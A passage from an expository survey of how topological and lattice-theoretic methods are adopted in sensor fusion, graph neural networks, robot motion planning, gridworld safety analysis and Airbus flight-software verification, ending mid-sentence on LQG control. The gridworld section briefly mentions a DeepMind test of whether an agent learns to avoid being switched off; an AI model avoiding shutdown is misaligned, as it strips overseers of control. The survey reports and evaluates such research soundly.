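The most likely user is the US Air Force. Ghrist presented his sheaf-based tracking method to it in 2015. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Topological Exploitation* (2020) is the final report of an in-house project that began later in 2015 and ran until 2019. The report lists sheaf theory among its subject terms, but the project instead used persistent homology, which tracks the holes in a data set as the scale changes, and statistics for comparing matrices.

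Schrader's *Topological Multimodal Sensor Data Analytics for Target Recognition and Information Exploitation*, a 2023 briefing from the laboratory, describes a target-recognition system that is also based on persistent homology. The system summarises each recording in 27 numbers and passes them to a neural network. It identified seven ground vehicles by sound without a mistake, but the test was easy because the test recordings were made within ten seconds of the training ones. With infrared images of two small drones, it was right 66.7% of the time. Sheaf theory appears only as a future direction, on the last slide of results and plans.

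The Griffiss Institute's *Topological Data Analysis Machine Learning Algorithm (TDAML)* offers a method of this kind to commercial partners. It suggests uses such as preventing collisions between autonomous vehicles, but names no customer. So the Air Force has worked on topological sensor fusion, but its publications are mostly about homology, and none shows routine use.

Combining sensor data with sheaves therefore gets adoption level 2, because it has worked on real data. Ten years after Robinson's paper, there is still no lag to report. The dummy collars' positions and the data from those six sessions would be enough for a fair test against the Kalman filter, without another field trial.

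### A second life in machine learning

Researchers who study *graph neural networks* have adopted sheaves more widely. These networks make predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as the grammatical role of each word in a text. The network gives each node a list of numbers and repeatedly mixes in the numbers of the node's neighbours. This works well if neighbours tend to be alike, but if they tend to differ, mixing blurs the differences that the network's predictions depend on, and after many rounds all the nodes may look the same.

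In sheaf terms, an ordinary network of this kind uses the identity map, which changes nothing, on every edge, so neighbours agree only if their numbers are equal. A *sheaf neural network* instead learns a restriction map for each end of each edge. *Sheaf-MPNN* (Borgi, Severino and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a conversation in which people hold private opinions and express them differently to different acquaintances. Two neighbours agree if what they express to each other matches, even if their private opinions differ.

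The first sheaf neural networks used hand-made maps and ran only on toy problems. *Neural Sheaf Diffusion* (2022) introduced learned maps and reported the first success on real data sets. It also proved that, with suitable maps, diffusion can separate classes of nodes that ordinary diffusion cannot. Applying this result to a trained network assumes that training finds suitable maps. Guadagnuolo, Borgi and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bochner–Weitzenböck Decomposition for Cellular Sheaf Laplacians, Curvature and Neural Sheaf Diffusion* that existing theory describes what these networks can represent, but not which maps training finds.

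In 2026, several groups tested whether the sheaf was responsible for the good results. Fiorini, Coppola and Liò (2026), in *Benchmarking Sheaf Neural Networks for Inductive Tasks*, ran 1,890 experiments on 14 data sets, most of which required predictions about graphs not seen in training. They varied the sheaf's design and switched on and off six ordinary components of modern networks, such as the shortcuts that carry a node's earlier numbers past a layer. The ordinary components explained 26.7% of the variation in performance, and the sheaf designs explained 21.1%.

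Those percentages depend on which options the researchers chose to vary, so the difference between them is weak evidence. They got a more informative result by keeping one sheaf design for every data set and tuning only the ordinary components. This scored 0.991 on a scale where picking the best design separately for each data set would score 1, so an engineer would gain almost nothing by customising the sheaf.

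Fiorini and colleagues then trained the best configurations fully and compared them with published results for other networks on 12 of the data sets. The sheaf networks did worse than the strongest competitor on all 12. They fell short by an average of 1.4% on the four data sets where the gap was smallest and 30% on the four where it was largest. For instance, their best average error in predicting a property of molecules from the ZINC collection was 0.088, compared with 0.057 for the leading network.

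In 2026, Hernandez Caralt and colleagues ran a more direct test by replacing the learned maps with the identity map on every edge throughout training. *Learned, Relied Upon, or Necessary?* (Liu, 2026) reports that the resulting networks matched several networks with learned maps on five standard data sets in which neighbours tend to differ.

Liu's own experiments help explain how learned maps can look essential when they aren't. When he shuffled the maps among the edges of 50 trained sheaf networks, every network got worse. On Minesweeper, a data set based on the game, replacing the maps with identity maps reduced the score by 0.371, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But these networks had been trained to work with their maps. When Liu trained a new network with identity maps from the start, it scored 0.945, slightly better than the original's 0.935. A network with one pair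 of learned maps per layer, shared by all the edges, scored 0.948 with less than 1% as many map parameters as the original.

On Roman-Empire, where the nodes are words and the task is to predict their grammatical roles, the full set of learned maps raised accuracy to 84.5%, 2.87 percentage points above the best of seven simpler alternatives. This makes sense because most links in that graph join words with different roles, and the pair of roles accounted for about half the variation in the learned maps. On the other three data sets, when Liu reassigned the maps to random links at every step, the networks still scored within 0.003 of the full version.

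Even the Roman-Empire result depended on the network around the sheaf. When Liu repeated part of the experiment with the 2022 design at its usual learning rate, a network with identity maps and some additional ordinary capacity beat the one with learned maps on all ten splits of the data. Learned maps are sometimes worth using, but a user has to train the simpler alternatives to find out whether they are.

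Tools for doing this are improving. In November 2026, Borgi and colleagues released a software library that covers 15 families of sheaf networks and works with a popular package for graph learning. Its developers include Fiorini, Coppola, Liò and Michael Bronstein, who is one of the inventors of the 2022 design, so for now the people building these tools are largely the same people who use them.

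The machine-learning use also gets adoption level 2. It has been tested on far more real data than the sensor use, but it has not beaten the strongest existing methods in the broadest comparison, and no product is known to rely on it. Robinson wanted to detect when sensors conflict, which could matter for safety, whereas sheaf neural networks are meant to improve predictions and don't guarantee that any particular prediction is right.

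## CAT(0) cube complexes: planning robot motion and finding dangerous states

Homology and sheaves help engineers interpret sensor data. Ghrist also studied how robots move, using *cube complexes*, which are spaces built by gluing cubes together along their faces. He was thinking of metamorphic robots, which consist of many identical units and change shape when the units climb over one another. In *The topology of reconfiguration*, Ghrist (2004) named groups at Johns Hopkins, MIT and the research centre PARC as the motivation, so roboticists were already working on the problem.

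### A map of every position

Ghrist presented the idea in *Shape Complexes for Metamorphic Robots* at a robotics workshop in December 2002. Abrams and Ghrist developed it into a general framework in *State complexes for metamorphic robots* (2004), and Ghrist and Peterson later extended the framework.

A *reconfigurable system* is a set of states with reversible moves between them. Each move changes one part of the system and may need other parts to be clear. For example, when a hexagonal unit of a robot pivots around its neighbour, it moves from one cell to another, and the cells in its path must be empty. Two moves are *independent* if neither changes anything the other needs. The robot can then make them in either order or at the same time.

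The *state complex* is a map of the robot's states and moves, with a point for each state, an edge for each move, a filled square for each pair of independent moves, a solid cube for each set of three independent moves, and so on. When the robot makes two independent moves at once, its state crosses a square diagonally.

Suppose an arm has three links, each pointing north (N) or east (E), and its base is fixed to the corner of a grid. It can turn its last link, or swap two neighbouring links that point in different directions. It has eight positions, and getting from EEE to NNN takes six moves. The arm can do it in five steps:

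EEE → EEN → ENE → NEN → NNE → NNN

The step from ENE to NEN combines two independent moves, swapping the first two links and turning the last one.

### Why curvature matters

A space is *CAT(0)* if its triangles are never fatter than triangles on flat paper. (The letters stand for the geometers Cartan, Alexandrov and Toponogov.) To test a triangle made of shortest paths, we draw one on paper with the same side lengths. The distance between any two points on the original triangle's sides must be no larger than the distance between the matching points on paper. Triangles on a saddle pass this test, while triangles on a ball fail.

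This rules out two different shortest paths between the same points. If there were two from P to Q, the first path would form a triangle with the two parts of the second path on either side of a point M. The sides PM and MQ would add up to PQ, so the triangle on paper would be a line segment, and points on the two paths at the same distance from P would match the same spot on it. Points in the space can't be farther apart than their matches on paper, so these points would coincide and the two paths would be the same.

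Mikhail Gromov proved that a cube complex is CAT(0) exactly when it passes two tests, which are much easier than checking every triangle. First, the complex must be in one piece, and every loop in it must be able to shrink to a point. Second, it must satisfy *Gromov's link condition* at each state. To check this condition, we draw a dot for each available move, join two dots if their moves span a square, fill in a triangle if three moves span a cube, and so on for larger groups. The condition holds if every group of dots that are all joined to each other is filled in. The corner of an empty cardboard box fails because each pair of its three edges shares a face, but the box has no solid cube inside. This failure is the "geometric defect" that AI safety researchers later looked for.

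State complexes of the original kind always satisfy the link condition, because moves that are independent in pairs are independent as a group. They can still have holes, and there may be equally short routes on either side of a hole. *Moving robots efficiently using the combinatorics of CAT(0) cubical complexes* (Ardila, Baker and Yatchak, 2012) gives the example of a single link that can move anywhere on a grid. Its complex is a set of empty squares joined at their corners, so it is not CAT(0). Whether an arm has the guarantee can therefore depend on whether its base is fixed.

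### From a theorem to a Python program

The complex soon becomes too large to build as the arm gets longer. An arm like the one above but with 20 links has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 positions. Ardila, Baker and Yatchak avoided building the complex by using a much smaller list of the changes that separate positions from one another. The list, called a *poset with inconsistent pairs*, records which changes must come before others and which can never both happen. For the 20-link arm, it has 20 × 21/2 = 210 entries.

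To plan a motion, a computer finds the changes that separate the current position from the target, makes all those whose prerequisites are complete, and repeats. The three-link arm has six changes to make, and the longest chain of prerequisites contains five of them, so any plan takes at least five steps. Finding the list for a new robot is the hard part. Ardila, Owen and Sullivant (2011) showed in *Geodesics in CAT(0) Cubical Complexes* that such a list exists for every CAT(0) cube complex, but each robot design needs its own proof.

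Researchers disagree somewhat about what a robot's path should minimise. *Why CAT(0) cube complexes should be replaced with median graphs* (2023) argues against relying on CAT(0) geometry in group theory but makes an exception for robots, because a CAT(0) shortest path moves an arm's joints together instead of one after another. But that path is shortest in straight-line distance, which counts two simultaneous moves as √2 times as long as one. Ardila, Baker and Yatchak knew of no application where this would be the right measure. They preferred to minimise the number of moves or the time taken, and their planner can do either once the complex is known to be CAT(0).

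For *The configuration space of a robotic arm in a tunnel* (2016), Ardila, Bastidas and colleagues wrote a Python program for an arm whose links can point up, down or right. The user enters the width of the tunnel and two positions. The program computes the fewest moves and the fewest steps between them, and animates the motion. An arm with six links in a tunnel two units wide has only 53 positions, but the method also works for much longer arms. In one example, two positions of a 23-link arm in a tunnel three units wide are 94 moves apart.

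*The configuration space of a robotic arm over a graph* (Denniston, Muth and Singh, 2021) extended the result to arms that climb above any network of points, including around a cylinder. *Markov chains, CAT(0) cube complexes, and enumeration* (2024) uses the same geometry to study how long a random process takes to reach the point where its starting state has almost no effect on its current one.

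No physical robot is known to have used these algorithms. In *CAT(0) geometry, robots, and society*, Ardila-Mantilla (2019) calls the model of the arm "very simplified, and probably far from direct applications". He describes a workshop for students in Colombia, who pointed out that he and his colleague didn't know much about the mechanics of robots. One student, Arlys Asprilla, later built an initial prototype of an arm, but Ardila-Mantilla does not say whether it ran the program.

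### How other planners do it

Roboticists can also plan motion without a CAT(0) space. A sampling-based planner tries random positions of the robot, discards those that involve a collision, and joins nearby ones until they connect the start to the goal. The basic version may not find the shortest path, but it can handle continuous joint angles and awkward obstacles, which the tunnel model leaves out. Ghrist probably knew about these methods, since his 2004 slides list Steven LaValle, who invented one of the best-known sampling-based planners, as a collaborator.

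Conflict-based search is a common way to plan paths for several robots on a grid. It plans a shortest path for each robot as if the others weren't there. If two robots would be in the same cell at the same time, it makes two copies of the plan, bars a different robot from that cell at that time in each copy, and replans only that robot's path. It repeats this with the shortest remaining plan until that plan has no conflicts, and the result is optimal. The search can become very slow when robots conflict often, but it never has to list every combination of robot positions. Work on it continues, for example in *Multi-Agent Path Finding Using Conflict-Based Search and Structural-Semantic Topometric Maps* (2025).

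Abrams and Ghrist's own algorithm could complement such planners. An engineer could give it a working sequence of moves from an ordinary planner, and it would shorten the total time by making independent moves simultaneously, without building the whole complex. Non-positive curvature, the local version of CAT(0), guarantees that the improvements do not get stuck at a poor solution. No published comparison shows how much time this would save. Researchers are still working on robots made of moving units, as in *Sliding Cubes in Parallel* (2026).

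Using state complexes to plan robot motion gets adoption level 1. It is still not in routine use 24 years after the 2002 workshop, so there is no lag to report.

### Looking for danger in gridworlds

Researchers have applied the same mathematics directly to AI safety. A *gridworld* is a room divided into square cells, with simulated agents that move between neighbouring ones. Researchers use gridworlds because they are easy to specify and analyse. DeepMind (2017) used one to test whether an agent learns to avoid being switched off. *Making progress in Trustworthy AI using DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds* (Ghoor and Shock, 2025) surveyed solutions to the set of tests that includes this one.

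*Detecting danger in gridworlds using Gromov's Link Condition* (2022), by Thomas Burns and Robert Tang, applies state complexes to gridworlds and reports that the link condition fails exactly where dangerous states appear. In the published version, Burns and Tang (2023) limited this claim to worlds with only agents and no objects to push, and called the work a proof of concept.

The smallest interesting case is a two-by-two room with two identical agents. It has six states, four with the agents in adjacent cells and two with them in diagonally opposite cells. From a diagonal state, either agent can step into either empty cell, and each of these four moves leads to a different one of the four states with adjacent agents. The two diagonal states therefore give eight edges in all.

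Two agents in the top row can step down together without interfering, which gives a filled square, and two agents in the left column can step right together, which gives another. The squares share only the two diagonal states, which are opposite corners of each square. The complex is therefore a ring with a hole in the middle, and one trip around it swaps the agents' positions.

Burns and Tang changed the original framework to represent this kind of movement better. If an agent has a two-by-two block to itself, it can walk around the block without circling anything, so they fill in that loop as a square too. They call such a walk a *dance*. The room above has no dances because the other agent is always in the way.

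Adding a third column makes the link condition fail for the first time. Put agent A in the top left cell and agent B in the bottom right:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A | empty | empty |
| Bottom | empty | empty | B |

A can step right or down, and these two moves span a square because A can dance in the left-hand block. B can step left independently of each of A's two steps, so each pair of the three moves spans a square. But the three moves together don't span a cube, because B's step takes it into the block where A would be dancing. The link is therefore a hollow triangle, like the corner of the cardboard box.

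A and B are a knight's move apart. The condition can also fail when two agents are two diagonal steps apart, because each can dance alone but their blocks share a cell. Burns and Tang proved that, in worlds with only agents, every failure involves a pair in one of these two arrangements. They had hoped to prove there were no defects, but "we found heaps of these little annoyances", Burns said in *Enter the Gridworld*, a press release from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology. The defects turned out to be related to safety.

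### Does curvature find the danger?

The press release, which suggests uses for warehouse robots and autonomous cars, goes too far in saying that the defects correlate "exactly" with potential collisions. In the two-by-two room, agents in diagonal cells can both step into the same empty cell on the next move, yet the link condition holds at all six states. In the knight's-move example, the condition fails even though the agents cannot collide if each takes one step.

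The link condition is not a sound collision alarm, because some collisions happen without a defect beforehand. Burns explained that the defect marks the moment before a collision. But two agents approaching each other along the same row are never a knight's move or two diagonal steps apart, so by Burns and Tang's theorem they never cause a defect. A warehouse aisle wide enough for only one robot has no room for a dance. In a three-by-three room with eight agents, up to four may be next to the only empty cell, yet Burns and Tang's results show no defects in any state of that room.

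The figures in *Detecting danger in gridworlds using Gromov's Link Condition* also differ slightly from a direct count. In a three-by-three room with two agents, eight of the 36 states have the agents a knight's move apart and two have them in opposite corners, so the condition should fail at ten. The figures imply eight, so the software may have missed the cases where two dances overlap.

The whole complex can also be hard to build because of its size. A ten-by-ten grid with five identical agents has 75,287,520 states. Burns and Tang point out that their theorem lets a program look for the two chess patterns without building the complex. However, a program that compares the agents' positions can just as easily check whether any two could enter the same cell next. With five agents, there are only ten pairs to compare at each step, and this check catches the head-on collisions that curvature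 misses.

Besides studying the complex's curvature, an engineer can find immediate collisions by looking for missing squares. Two moves into the same cell are not independent, so the complex has no filled square for them. But finding out whether a square is missing requires checking whether the two moves conflict, which is the same as checking for the collision directly.

Researchers can reasonably hope that geometry might reveal dangers nobody thought to check for. Burns and Tang did not set out to find collisions, and Burns suggests adding doors, buttons and enemies to study the geometry of more complicated worlds. So far, though, researchers have linked defects to danger only in worlds without objects, where the danger was already easy to describe. A geometric map of possible moves also can't show which moves an agent will learn to choose, which is what DeepMind's off-switch test measured.

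As of December 2026, no known follow-up applies the link condition to a trained AI system or a real robot. The closest recent work uses different mathematics. *TopoExplore* (2026) rewards a simulated explorer for finding places where a measure of curvature marks doorways and bottlenecks. In one set of eight-chamber mazes, the explorer entered every chamber in 28 of 30 runs, while an established method called Go-Explore did so in none. This test measured how efficiently the explorer searched, not whether it avoided danger. *Distributed Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems under Topological Constraints* (2026) uses topology to coordinate robots but does not test Burns and Tang's idea. The gridworld method therefore gets adoption level 1 too.

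### Comparing evolutionary trees

CAT(0) cube complexes have had more success with data in biology. Billera, Holmes and Vogtmann published their space of evolutionary trees in 2001, before Ghrist's workshop paper, so it was not a by-product of the robot work. Biologists often have several candidate trees for the same species, because different genes or algorithms can lead to different trees. *Tree space* has a point for every possible tree, so biologists can measure how far apart two candidates are and find an average.

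With three species, A, B and C, there are three ways to choose the closest pair. Each choice gives a half-line of trees, and a tree's distance from the end of the half-line is the length of the branch that the pair shares. The three half-lines meet where that length is zero. Suppose one tree groups A with B on a branch of length 0.3 and another groups A with C on a branch of length 0.2. To get from the first tree to the second, the first branch must shrink to zero before the second grows, so the trees are 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 apart. Their average is the tree halfway along that path, which still groups A with B, but on a branch of length 0.05.

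For more species, the half-lines become higher-dimensional pieces and the shortest path is harder to find, but there is always exactly one because tree space is CAT(0). Owen and Provan found the first algorithm that computes it in polynomial time, so the running time does not grow exponentially with the number of species. Ardila, Owen and Sullivant then generalised the search for such paths to all CAT(0) cube complexes, so ideas from biology helped the mathematics of robots.

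Ardila-Mantilla suggests using these distances to spot outliers when ten algorithms propose ten different trees. Free software, including the distory package for the statistical language R, computes the distances, and statisticians have applied them to real genetic data. This evidence supports adoption level 2 but not level 4, because the availability of software does not show that biologists outside this specialty use it routinely. Adoption is also easier here than in collision avoidance, because a wrong distance between two trees endangers nobody.

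## Lattice theory: proving that flight software cannot crash

No aircraft maker can test every possible flight, so engineers at Airbus use software that works out facts about every run of a flight-control program at once. Patrick and Radhia Cousot (1977) based this method, called *abstract interpretation*, on lattice theory, a branch of algebra with nineteenth-century roots.

### Describing every run at once

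A *lattice* is an ordered collection in which any two members have a smallest member above both and a largest member below both. Intervals form a lattice when "above" means "contains". The smallest interval containing both 0–3 and 7–9 is 0–9, and the largest interval inside both 0–5 and 3–9 is 3–5.

A program variable may take a huge number of values across all possible runs. An analyser replaces these values with a simpler description, such as an interval. An *abstract domain* is a lattice of such descriptions, with rules for how each instruction changes them.

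The *concretisation* γ turns a description back into the set of values that it allows, so γ(0–3) = {0, 1, 2, 3}. The *abstraction* α goes the other way and finds the smallest description that covers a set. For example, α({0, 3}) = 0–3, which also allows 1 and 2. The two maps form a *Galois connection* if, for every set *S* and description *A*:

α(*S*) is below or equal to *A* exactly when *S* is contained in γ(*A*)

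This means every set has a best description. In some domains, some sets have no best description (there is no smallest polygon around a disc, for instance), but an analyser can still be sound using γ alone.

Soundness here means that the rules never omit a possible value. If a variable is in 0–3 and the program adds 1, the new description must allow at least 1, 2, 3 and 4. Any extra values it allows can cause false alarms.

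### Bounding a loop

Suppose an array *a* has 100 elements, numbered 0 to 99, and a program sets them all to zero:

```
i = 0
while i < 100:
    a[i] = 0
    i = i + 1
```

The analyser has to show that *i* is always between 0 and 99 when the program uses it as an index. Let *u* be the largest value that *i* can have at the `while` test. Only values up to 99 enter the loop, which adds 1 to them, so each round of analysis updates the bound as follows:

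new *u* = min(*u*, 99) + 1

The bound rises from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and so on until it stops changing at 100, a *fixed point*. Since *i* starts in the interval 0–100 and no pass through the loop takes it outside, it stays in that interval on every run. The loop body runs only when *i* passes the test, which limits it to 0–99, so the index stays in bounds.

This took 100 rounds, and other loops would take millions or never settle. *Widening* is a rule that forces the analysis to finish. In its simplest form, if a bound is still growing, it replaces that bound with infinity. Here the upper bound grows from 0 to 1, so widening changes the interval to 0–∞. Another round gives an upper bound of min(∞, 99) + 1 = 100, which is inside that interval, so the analyser can stop.

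The array access is already safe, because the test still limits the index to 99. But the analyser has only proved that *i* is at least 100 after the loop, so it would raise a false alarm if the next instruction used *i* − 1 as an index. *Narrowing* removes this alarm by replacing the infinite bound with the 100 from the extra round. The analyser can then prove that *i* is exactly 100 after the loop, so *i* − 1 is 99.

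### Variables that depend on each other

Intervals describe each variable separately, which can also cause false alarms. Suppose a program reads two positions, *first* and *last*, each between 0 and 9. It checks that *first* is no larger than *last*, then uses *last* − *first* as an index. The index is always between 0 and 9, but subtracting one interval from the other gives −9 to 9, so the analyser warns about a negative index.

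The *octagon domain* removes this alarm by also recording limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables. After the check, it records that *first* − *last* ≤ 0, so the index cannot be negative. On a graph of two variables, these limits define a region with at most eight sides, hence the name.

The running time grows with the cube of the number of variables, so a single octagon analysis of 10,000 variables would take on the order of a trillion steps. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007; first presented in 2003) explains how the Astrée analyser avoided this. It grouped variables that the program uses together, which gave 2,600 octagons averaging four variables each. Only 400 of them improved the results. Engineers could run the full analysis overnight to find the useful octagons, then use only those the next day.

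### From 1,200 false alarms to none

The École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée in November 2001. Airbus already knew the researchers from a European project on checking critical software. Mauborgne writes in *ASTRÉE* that the users of such a tool cannot hire highly educated experts or investigate too many false alarms.

General-purpose analysers could not meet the second constraint. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, they typically raise false alarms on 10–20% of a program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations.

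Blanchet and colleagues started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, such as a division by zero or an access outside an array, so they could presume that every alarm their analyser raised was false. They traced alarms back to their causes, improved the analyser and ran it again. A single improvement often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms.

One improvement dealt with counters that go up by at most one each time flight-control software repeats its main loop, which happens at every tick of a clock. An analysis that uses only intervals would conclude that such a counter could eventually become too large for the computer to store. Astrée's *clock domain* compares the counter with the number of ticks, which the user limits according to the longest time the system will run. In one Airbus analysis the limit was 3.6 million ticks, or ten hours if a tick lasts 10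 milliseconds, while a 32-bit counter can hold more than two billion.

Digital filters, which smooth out noisy signals, needed a new domain too. A simple filter computes its next output from the last two, *X* and *Y*, and an input *t*:

next output = 1.5*X* − 0.7*Y* + *t*

Suppose *t* is between −1 and 1. If the analyser has only the bounds −*m* and *m* for *X* and *Y*, the next output could be as large as 2.2*m* + 1. The interval more than doubles at every step, so the analyser warns of an overflow. The filter is in fact stable, because the quantity *X*² − 1.5*XY* + 0.7*Y*² shrinks to 0.7 of its value at each step when there is no input. With input, it never exceeds about 37.5 if it starts below that. This confines *X* and *Y* to an ellipse, so the output never exceeds about 13.8 in size, ignoring rounding errors. The researchers noticed this pattern while inspecting warnings and built an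 *ellipsoid domain* to find such limits automatically.

The main program had 132,000 lines of C code. The improvements reduced its false alarms from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 in some versions. The analysis took 1 hour 40 minutes on an ordinary computer, or 40 minutes with only the useful octagons. In November 2003, Astrée took 1 hour 20 minutes to prove that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines, had no run-time errors.

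### Engineers and theorists on the same alarms

Airbus engineers then used Astrée themselves. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe a control program with about 200,000 lines after preprocessing. Each analysis took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms.

Many of the alarms came from a routine called SYNC. The calculated range of one signal grew 200-fold as the signal passed through SYNC, and grew by even more the next time. None of the available settings helped, so the engineers extracted a small example for Astrée's developers, who found that the analyser was widening too often and added an option to widen less often. Widening half as often left 327 alarms.

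The engineers could deal with the next large group of alarms themselves. These came from a routine that looked up values in a table and divided by the difference between two neighbouring entries. In the table the engineers examined, each entry was more than 1 greater than the one before, so the difference could not be zero. But Astrée had merged all the positions in the table, so its analysis no longer recorded which entries were neighbours. When the engineers instructed it to analyse each position separately, 11 alarms remained.

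Some of the remaining alarms were true. In one case, the program checks that two hardware registers both hold at least 25, then reads them again and divides by their sum. The values may change between the two reads, so the sum could be zero. Delmas and Souyris report that an industrial user who was not an expert in the method eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero.

Every alarm needs investigating, because a true one can hide others. If a program divides by *x* twice and *x* might be zero, Astrée reports only the first division. It assumes that the program stops there if *x* is zero, so it treats *x* as nonzero at the second.

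A different Airbus program shows why the engineers needed continuing support from Astrée's developers. The program read a list of entries from a table, starting at a position between 0 and 1,117 and continuing for a length between 2 and 342. Taken separately, those ranges allow reads up to position 1,458, but the meaningful data ended at 1,118. The starting position and length were related so that every actual read stayed within the data. Octagons can record such a relation, but Astrée still raised a false alarm after the engineers set it to analyse the cases separately. The developers had to improve how it combined octagons with intervals. Delmas and Souyris concluded that a tool like this needs a one-to-one relationship between customer and supplier.

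### Why flight software was a good place to start

The 1977 theory showed how to make an analyser sound, but left open whether it would be precise enough to be useful. Flight software made precision easier to achieve. The programs Astrée targets do not allocate memory while running, and their functions do not call themselves. Software generates much of their code from engineers' diagrams, so the same patterns recur, and a domain designed for one filter can remove alarms in many other places.

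The property to prove was also clear from the start. The C standard and the details of the computer determine which operations count as run-time errors, so nobody had to write a formal description of everything the aircraft should do.

Airbus had strong financial reasons to want such a tool. By 2018, verification made up about 70% of the cost of developing its avionics software, according to *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018). French public research bodies supported Astrée's development, while Airbus provided real programs and engineers who could explain them. The researchers could not ask Airbus to change its existing code to suit the analyser, and Blanchet and colleagues could not see the high-level design from which most of that code was generated.

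### Credit from certifiers

*Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) reports that two other tools based on abstract interpretation helped certify Airbus software before Astrée did. aiT calculates an upper limit on how long a task can take, and Stackanalyzer calculates an upper limit on how much memory a task's stack, its temporary working storage, can use.

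Airbus had to qualify both tools under the 1992 standard by checking that they gave the expected results on a representative set of cases. The method's soundness is a theorem, but the evidence that a particular tool implements it correctly came partly from testing.

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to the current standard, covers abstract interpretation, as *Obtaining DO-178C Certification Credits by Static Program Analysis* explains. EASA, the European aviation regulator, recognises the standard and the supplement in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. An applicant still has to show which certification objectives the analysis meets and qualify the tool.

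Abstract interpretation therefore gets adoption level 5. Its lag is harder to determine, because accounts of Astrée's early use differ. The École Normale Supérieure dates Airbus's operational use to the end of 2004, shortly before the A380 first flew. But in 2009, Souyris and colleagues still listed proofs with Astrée among the techniques Airbus was validating for future projects. By 2018, Airbus was introducing a process that includes Astrée on all its new avionics projects. Brahmi and colleagues admitted that the company's earlier use of formal tools had done little for efficiency.

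We have a firmer date for the other two tools, which Airbus was using for certification by 2009 at the latest, at most 32 years after the 1977 paper. If Astrée was in routine use by the end of 2004, the lag was 27 years. Astrée went from the start of development to the A340 proof in only two years, so most of the delay came before anyone built an analyser for this kind of program.

Astrée has been on sale since December 2009. Its maker, AbsInt, reports that in 2008 Astrée also found no run-time errors in a C version of the docking software for a European cargo spacecraft. The company's leaflet also lists users in the car, medical and nuclear industries.

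### What the proof leaves out

Souyris and Delmas point out in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that proving a program has no run-time errors, such as division by zero, does not prove that it is safe. The program can still steer an aircraft the wrong way. Airbus also has to check timing, memory use, rounding errors and whether the program does what its designers intended.

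Even for run-time errors, the proof depends on assumptions that may be false. The user tells Astrée the range of every hardware input and how long the system will run. If a faulty sensor sends a value outside its stated range, the proof no longer applies. For their 200,000-line program, Delmas and Souyris also had to rewrite or remove some low-level code that Astrée could not read.

Another gap is that the proof covers the C program, but the aircraft runs machine code. A bug in the compiler, which translates C into machine code, could introduce an error that the proof does not cover. Airbus's newer process reduces this risk with a compiler that has been formally verified by machine-checked proof.

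Astrée's precision depends on the kind of program it analyses. Extending it to asynchronous software, whose tasks can interrupt one another, was "much harder", according to *INS*, the French research agency ANR's description of the project. In *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues (2025) call sound analysis indispensable in safety-critical embedded systems but report limited uptake in desktop and web applications. At the seminar they describe, Patrick Cousot listed remaining obstacles, including libraries without precise specifications and a lack of education in static analysis.

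### From flight software to neural networks

Researchers have also used abstract interpretation to check neural networks. A network's calculations are simpler than those in flight software and consist mostly of multiplying, adding and replacing negative numbers with zero. An analyser can start with an interval for each input and work through the network to find limits on its outputs. The usual aim is to prove *local robustness*, meaning that no small change to a particular input, such as a photograph, changes the network's answer.

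Intervals cause the same kind of false alarm here. Suppose a tiny network takes a brightness *x* between 0.4 and 0.6 and scores "cat" as 3*x* + 0.1 and "dog" as 3*x*. The intervals for the two scores, 1.3–1.9 and 1.2–1.8, overlap, so the analyser cannot rule out "dog", even though "cat" is always 0.1 ahead. Recording both scores as formulas in *x* removes the false alarm.

The α,β-CROWN verifier, which won the 2025 international competition for such tools, uses linear formulas of this kind and splits difficult cases into smaller ones. Its developers say it can handle image-processing networks with millions of parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The largest language models have hundreds of billions or more. At the 2025 seminar, Antoine Miné, who developed the octagon domain, presented work on using intervals to check the stability of decision trees. Decision trees are much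 simpler than neural networks, but the title still limited the claim to "small" models.

Robustness proofs are limited by more than size. They cover only small changes to selected inputs, and they do not show that the original answers were right. The C standard helped define what counts as an error in flight software, but no comparable standard defines a harmful chatbot answer. This use of abstract interpretation gets adoption level 2 because it works on real trained networks but is not known to be in routine use outside research.

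## Operator theory: control systems that tolerate errors in their own model

Astrée analyses a program whose full text the engineers have, but engineers who design a controller for a submarine or a satellite never know exactly how the vehicle will respond. They work from equations that approximate its behaviour, and a guarantee about the equations may not hold for the vehicle.

A *feedback controller* measures what a machine (the *plant*) is doing, compares this with what it should be doing, and corrects the difference. In the 1960s, theorists learned to compute the controller that, for a given model of the plant, minimizes a weighted sum of error and control effort, averaged over random noise. Their method, LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) control, uses a Kalman filter to estimate the plant's state from noisy measurements, then multiplies the estimate by fixed numbers to get the commands.

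### Optimal but fragile

*Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997) recounts that the first realistic trials of LQG went badly. In one simulation, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader, a fighter aircraft, concluded that designers needed "common sense pragmatic techniques" to correct what the theory produced.

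A controller that can measure the plant's whole state directly needs no Kalman filter. In that case, the optimal design stays stable even if any actuator is as little as half as strong as the model assumes, or stronger by any amount. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that the optimal design has no guaranteed margin for such errors once a filter is included.

Doyle proved this with a plant that has only two state variables:

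d*x*₁/d*t* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *w*

d*x*₂/d*t* = *x*₂ + *u* + *w*

Here *u* is the command and *w* is random noise. The sensor measures *x*₁, with some noise of its own. Without control, both variables grow exponentially. The designer chooses a penalty *q* for errors and estimates the strength σ of the noise, and the optimal controller then depends on two numbers, *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the real actuator is *m* times as strong as the one in the model, the system can be stable only if:

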